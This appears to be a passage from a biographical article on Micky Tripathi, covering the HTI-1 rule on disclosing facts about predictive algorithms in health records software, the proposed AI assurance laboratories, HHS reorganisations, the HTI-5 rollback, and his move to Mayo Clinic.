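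The duties apply to developers of certified health IT and cover the predictive tools they supply as part of their certified products. This leaves out many companies that make medical AI but still reaches most American patients. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that certified software supports the care provided by 78 percent of office-based physicians and more than 96 percent of hospitals.

For each such tool, the developer must give users plain-language descriptions of 31 facts ("source attributes" in the rule), arranged in nine groups. The developer may mark 11 of these facts as unavailable.

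| Group | Source attributes | May be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and input variables | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 | 0 |
| Validation on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured validity, fairness and effect on patients | 5 | 3 |
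| Monitoring over time and results in local data | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

The right-hand column shows the weakest part of the scheme. A developer must always describe how it built the tool and how well the tool performed on data from the original source. It can leave blank whether the tool worked anywhere else and whether it reduced deaths or shortened hospital stays. These optional details are the facts a hospital most needs before it buys. However, ONC could hardly require a developer to report a study that nobody had done, and buyers can treat a visible "not available" as a warning.

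The developer must also analyse the risks to each tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, take steps to reduce them, and have policies for acquiring, managing and using data. It must make a summary of these risk management practices public, but the source attributes need only be available to users the hospital selects.

Developers had to comply by 1 January 2025 and keep the information current after that. The requirement also became part of ONC's definition of a basic EHR on that date, so vendors of full records systems could not easily avoid it. Less than a year later, HHS issued a deregulatory proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025).

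### Checking a sepsis tool

ONC wanted users to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. It did not set a minimum standard for any of these qualities, so each hospital has to decide for itself whether an algorithm is good enough. Certification does not mean that ONC has approved an algorithm or vouched for its accuracy.

A rural hospital's EHR vendor might supply a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Before switching it on, the doctor in charge of clinical software can check the training data entry in the tool's source attributes. She might find that the model was trained on adults at three large city hospitals. If her own patients are older and arrive later in their illness, she has reason to doubt that the tool's warnings will suit them.

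She then checks whether the model uses race as an input. If it does, the developer must describe how well the training data represented different racial groups. This information would not settle whether using race is justified, but it would give her a reason to compare missed cases and false alarms between groups. Finally, she looks for validation on outside data. If another hospital has tested the tool, the entry should identify the tester, the setting and the kinds of patients. If the entry is marked "not available", she could run the tool silently on her own patients for a few months and record the results in the same system, since HTI-1 requires the software to let selected users add and change source attributes.

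In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's widely used sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. The model missed about two-thirds of those who developed sepsis and performed substantially worse than Epic had reported, so a buyer who saw only Epic's figures would have been misled.

The rural doctor in this example has the time and training to read the source attributes. HTI-1 does not require anyone to read them, and the nurse who answers the alarm at night may not be able to see them. A small hospital with no specialist in clinical software could turn the tool on without reading them.

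### The dispute over the proposal

ONC, under Tripathi, explained in the rule why it chose to require disclosure. EHRs supply much of the data used to train medical algorithms and often deliver the results to doctors, so they are a practical place to put information about both. ONC cited a 2019 report by the National Academy of Medicine that called for systematic reporting on the data, workings and performance of healthcare AI. It thought numerical standards were premature because researchers had not agreed on how to measure qualities such as fairness. It also expected better information to increase trust and lead to wider use. The approach resembles the one Tripathi's task force took in 2014, when it preferred published data and market pressure to direct regulation.

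Most commenters supported the aim, but many disputed the details. The proposal applied to any predictive tool that a certified EHR "enabled or interfaced with", including tools from other companies and models that hospitals had built themselves. Vendors objected that they would be responsible for software they had not written. Some commenters argued that ONC had no authority over uncertified products. ONC replied that Congress had included decision support in its definition of an EHR, but it limited the final requirements to tools that the developer supplies.

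Because of that concession, if the rural hospital buys its sepsis tool from a start-up, its EHR must provide fields for the source attributes, but HTI-1 does not require anybody to fill them in. ONC also dropped a proposal that the EHR should clearly indicate when another company's information was missing. The hospital can still demand the source attributes as a condition of purchase, and it can use the standard list to decide what to ask for.

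Vendors also feared that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The final rule calls for plain-language descriptions, not source code or training data, which removes the most serious risk. A competitor could still learn something from a full description of a model's inputs and the patients whose data trained it, so a developer worried about this has an incentive to write vaguely.

ONC reduced the compliance burden by dropping proposed requirements for detailed risk management documentation and for a formal statement about whether a product worked with predictive tools. It had also wanted EHRs to record how users responded to each piece of advice. After commenters warned that this would reduce decision support to yes-or-no prompts, ONC kept the requirement only for conventional tools based on published evidence. It refused to move the deadline for the algorithm provisions, although it delayed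 nearly every other standard and certification requirement in the rule.

ONC also refused to exempt whole classes of software. Makers of medical devices said they were already regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the safety and effectiveness of software that counts as a device. ONC replied that the two agencies had different purposes, and that a manufacturer with FDA clearance would already have much of the information. Others wanted to exempt low-risk administrative tools. ONC cited research on racial bias in appointment scheduling, which shows that a tool can affect care without making a diagnosis. Some considered large language models too different to include. ONC answered that developers could still give users valuable information about them, and that the 31 attributes were a minimum.

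Some critics thought the rule was too weak and wanted developers to validate their tools for all patient populations. One objected that the proposal did not require testing for bias across those populations. ONC answered that users would be able to see whether anyone had done such testing. A developer can therefore sell a tool that nobody has tested outside the hospitals where it was built, as long as the developer discloses this in the entry for outside validation.

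## Federal AI role, departure and Mayo Clinic, mid-2024 to 2026

HHS made Tripathi its acting chief AI officer in late May 2024, on top of his job at ONC. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, an agency's chief AI officer promotes the agency's use of AI and manages the risks. HHS had had such a post since 2021, but the White House budget office now required an executive-level official to hold it, and Greg Singleton, chief AI officer since 2022, moved aside. HHS gave no exact date for the change, but Alder's *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official* reports that the department's website still listed Singleton on 14 May.

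Tripathi held the post for about seven months while HHS searched for a permanent official. Meghan Dierks, a Harvard Medical School professor who had been chief data officer of the software company Komodo Health, took over on 30 December, according to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios*. Later biographies of Tripathi often omit "acting" from his title.

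### The July 2024 reorganisation

In July 2024, HHS moved responsibility for technology and data policy from its administrative arm to ONC. The Federal Register (2024) notice renamed ONC as ASTP/ONC and gave Tripathi a second title, Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy. It also created an Office of the Chief Technology Officer there, with a chief AI officer and a chief data officer. The chief AI officer reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Tripathi. "With the expanded role, I guess I report to myself," he said in Washington Technology's *Inside the HHS reorganization to prioritize AI and emerging tech* (2024).

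Tripathi explained the change a week after the announcement, in FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*. HHS had been assembling teams "in an ad hoc manner" whenever a question about data or AI came up. The chief information officer, who had overseen this work, already had a "huge job" keeping the department's own systems in order, while AI and data strategy dealt more with the outside world. Under the new arrangement, Tripathi's office would test new technology, then hand it to the chief information officer to install across the department.

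ONC employed about 180 people, but only three people at department level had worked on AI before the move, and two of them had only just arrived. Tripathi called filling the three senior posts "job one". HHS filled the last of them in January 2025, the month he left.

His next priority was a set of rules for the department's own use of AI. As with HTI-1, Tripathi treated rules as a way to encourage adoption. He wanted employees to embrace the tools and not "shy away from them" for fear of breaking a rule. He also wanted policies to be consistent across agencies. If the National Institutes of Health had one on using generative AI in peer review, for example, the other agencies' policies should match it.

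He was enthusiastic about AI. In GovCIO's *How Agencies Are Tackling AI for Health Care*, he described it as a way of "compressing that administrative time" and cited a survey in which, as he recalled, 60 to 70 percent of doctors used general-purpose models to check for drug interactions. He also saw his earlier work as preparation for AI. In September 2024, GovCIO quoted him as saying that TEFCA and ONC's standard data set were "enriching that fertile field of data" that AI tools could draw on.

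### Laboratories to test medical AI

HTI-1 let a developer mark outside validation as "not available". A week after HHS announced the rule in December 2023, Tripathi and eight co-authors published a proposal in the medical journal JAMA that could have filled this gap. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) called for a network of laboratories to test medical AI independently of the companies that made it. The co-authors included John Halamka, who had helped start the Argonaut Project and was now president of Mayo Clinic Platform, Mayo's data and AI business, and Troy Tazbaz, who led the FDA's digital health centre.

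Earlier research had found more than 200 recommendations on how to report an AI model's performance or describe its data, and researchers' criteria varied so much that hospitals could not easily compare algorithms. Mayo Clinic Platform (2024) likened imposing order to "herding cats".

The laboratories would have covered more than HTI-1 did. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they would evaluate models supplied by EHR vendors, other companies and hospitals themselves, including scheduling and billing tools that the FDA did not regulate. They could check a model's accuracy and bias, and how well clinicians worked with it. They could also help developers fix problems, monitor models in use, and publish results in a public national registry. The JAMA paper suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches. It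 acknowledged alternatives, such as government-run or commercial laboratories, or helping developers test their products locally.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members included Mayo Clinic, Google and Microsoft, took up the plan. Its laboratories would test models on the records of past patients. To test a sepsis model, a laboratory could feed it the information doctors had at the time and count how many of the patients who later developed sepsis it flagged. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, who also co-wrote the JAMA paper, argued that this would cost less than clinical trials at several hospitals. Shamim Nemati of the University of California San Diego preferred such trials, under government regulation. Old records can show whether a warning would have been correct, but not whether doctors would have acted on it or whether the patient would have done better.

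The fiercest objections were about who would run the laboratories. Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, expected major universities to host them, and many of these were developing AI themselves or with large technology companies. Reader (2024) quoted Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and so had its own stake. She warned that products from the reviewers' own incubators could be "in direct competition" with those they judged. Republican members of Congress made a related complaint. In a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo, meaning that the industry's dominant companies would control its oversight.

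CHAI replied that anybody could join. Anderson said 1,800 organisations had joined, more than 600 of them health systems, and that small rural hospitals could become laboratories too. Halamka promised membership fees on a sliding scale. Michael Pencina, a CHAI board member and JAMA co-author, said large technology companies had only one of the board's seven votes. These answers address who sets the standards but not Yoo's complaint, because a laboratory with a rival product has a conflict of interest however many start-ups belong to the coalition. CHAI could have barred laboratories from testing their competitors, but in October 2024 about 80 people from its member organisations were still discussing how laboratories should disclose conflicts and who would pay them. One participant suggested that the buyer and the developer split the cost, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash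 out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*.

### Leaving CHAI's board

Tripathi and Tazbaz had joined CHAI's board as non-voting federal liaisons when it became a non-profit in March 2024. Both resigned in early July. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that his new AI role involved working across every agency in the department, which "puts me into situations that could present conflicts". He added that his departure was no reflection on CHAI or its mission. The FDA said Tazbaz left because the agency no longer needed to be involved at board level.

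The resignations came less than three weeks after Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA to criticise its involvement with CHAI, so political pressure may have contributed. But Tripathi's explanation also fits the dates, since he had become acting chief AI officer only weeks earlier. He did not withdraw ONC from the coalition, and CHAI (2024) told members that ONC staff were still active in its work groups.

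The department kept promoting the idea after he left the board. In September 2024, Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm announced that the administration would launch a national network of laboratories. Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

### The AI Strategic Plan

The idea also appeared in the *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health*, which HHS released on 10 January 2025, ten days before the change of administration. HHS credited the plan to its AI Task Force, which Tripathi co-chaired, and to other staff.

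The plan had four goals: to encourage innovation and adoption, to promote trustworthy development and responsible use, to widen access to AI, and to train workforces to use it well. These goals applied to medical research, medical products, healthcare delivery, human services (such as benefits for poor families) and public health. Two more chapters covered cybersecurity and the department's internal operations. HHS wanted AI to shorten drug development, translate for patients who spoke little English and predict outbreaks. It warned that inaccurate AI could harm people or cause them to be refused services, and it wanted humans to oversee the use of AI.

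The plan did not bind hospitals or companies. HHS stated that it created no rights or obligations for any member of the public and did not change or interpret existing regulations. The hospital association AHA (2025) also saw no immediate regulatory impact. The plan built on HTI-1, which bound developers through its own legal force. On testing, HHS said only that it might consider new rules to support a public-private approach, and it cited the JAMA article. The plan assigned work to the department's own agencies and put the chief AI officer in charge of carrying it out, but a new administration could change those assignments.

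### What his successors kept and removed

Tripathi left office in January 2025 with the Biden administration, and most of his AI work there did not last. Dierks soon left the post of chief AI officer. In April, Politico reported that the post had gone to Peter Bowman-Davis, a Yale student on leave, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps AI chief*. By December 2025, Clark Minor was acting chief AI officer and HHS had published a new AI strategy. Digital Health Insights' *HHS releases strategic plan to make AI “a practical layer of value”* (2025) quotes Minor's aim of "harnessing AI to empower our workforce", which was close to what Tripathi had wanted for the department's staff.

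On 31 March 2026, HHS reversed the 2024 reorganisation. It abolished the title of Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, restored ONC's old name, and returned the technology, data and AI posts to the chief information officer, a post Minor held by then. HHS (2026) argued that it could build shared platforms faster if these posts sat with the people who ran its computer systems. Tripathi had separated them because he thought strategy would get too little attention in the chief information officer's office. Both arguments are reasonable, but the 2024 structure lasted only 20 months, and all its senior posts were filled for even less of that time, which was too short a trial to judge it fairly. ONC kept a leading role in coordinating policy on AI in clinical care.

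CHAI gave up the laboratories around the start of President Trump's second term but did not announce this until June 2025. Anderson later called the idea a misstep. He said CHAI had assumed that hospitals mainly wanted help choosing AI products, when they were more worried about monitoring the ones they already had. CHAI turned to recommending companies that sell monitoring services.

Even so, in October 2025, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They also complained that it had had Biden appointees on its board while HHS was planning outside audits of AI developers. Tripathi, one of those appointees, had no vote and had left the board two months before Palm announced the network, but he had publicly backed the idea as an author before joining. The American Heart Association has since begun work on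 a smaller laboratory for heart-related AI, which suggests that there was some interest in independent testing outside CHAI.

The largest reversal concerned HTI-1. In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification programme and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the source attribute requirements, which ONC called the AI "model card" requirements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC proposed this because nobody had demonstrated that the information was clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

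The first reason is partly convincing, because a disclosure that nobody reads costs developers money without helping patients. But developers had been required to make these disclosures for less than a year when ONC proposed to end the requirement. Researchers had little time to study whether the disclosures led hospitals to choose better tools, so a lack of evidence was to be expected whether or not the rule worked.

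ONC released the final version on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the agency had scaled back its original plan considerably, removing 14 criteria instead of 34 and postponing its proposed changes to the information blocking rules. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that the rule still removed the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the projected saving from the whole rule, not just the algorithm provisions. The rule takes effect at the end of December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. HTI-1's algorithm requirements were therefore still formally in force in early December.

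EHR vendors welcomed the final rule overall. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and delayed the information blocking changes, though its statement did not mention the algorithm provisions. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) was more critical, contrasting the decision with records from Medicare's AI pilot, which emerged the same week, as an example of what checking on AI developers can reveal.

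HTI-5 was more favorable to Tripathi's work on interoperability. HHS described FHIR-based APIs as the foundation for future certification and removed many older requirements to make room for them. It also wants the APIs to "move beyond read-only interactions", as Tripathi's task force had recommended in 2014.

### Mayo Clinic

Without HTI-1's requirements, a hospital that wants to know how an algorithm was trained will have to ask the vendor, which may not answer. Tripathi was by then working for a hospital system, Mayo Clinic, which had appointed him chief AI implementation officer in April 2025. A spokesperson confirmed the appointment in *Former HHS leader to steer Mayo’s AI implementation* (Becker's Hospital Review).

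Tripathi already knew Mayo Clinic from the Argonaut Project and his work with Halamka. Mayo was a founding member of CHAI and one of the large institutions that critics feared would gain too much control over which AI products reached the market. By the time he arrived, CHAI had dropped the laboratories that prompted this fear.

Implementation means turning a model that performs well in research into one that clinicians can rely on every day. A research team usually develops a model on old, cleaned records. Before a hospital uses the model on patients, staff need to check that it works with live data, which may arrive late or have gaps, and decide who will see its output and what that person should do about it. They may also run it silently at first, as the rural hospital could with its sepsis tool.

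The work continues after the hospital switches the model on, because a model can lose accuracy when the laboratory changes a test, doctors adopt a new treatment or the hospital starts to serve different patients. Its average accuracy can also stay high while it gets worse for one group of patients. Somebody has to check for these problems regularly and have the authority to turn the model off.

This monitoring is expensive. Anderson recalled talking in early 2025 with people at a hospital he described only as one of the best resourced in the country. It was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to do the same for many more. Mara Lederman of Signal1, a company that sells monitoring software, said health systems going from 50 AI tools to 100 or 300 were finding that methods designed for pilot projects would not work.

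HTI-1 would have given Mayo only part of what it needed for this work, because the rule did not cover models that a hospital built for itself. When Mayo buys a tool, its size helps it get the same information from the seller by contract. Buyers like the rural hospital, which have much less bargaining power, stood to gain most from a federal requirement.
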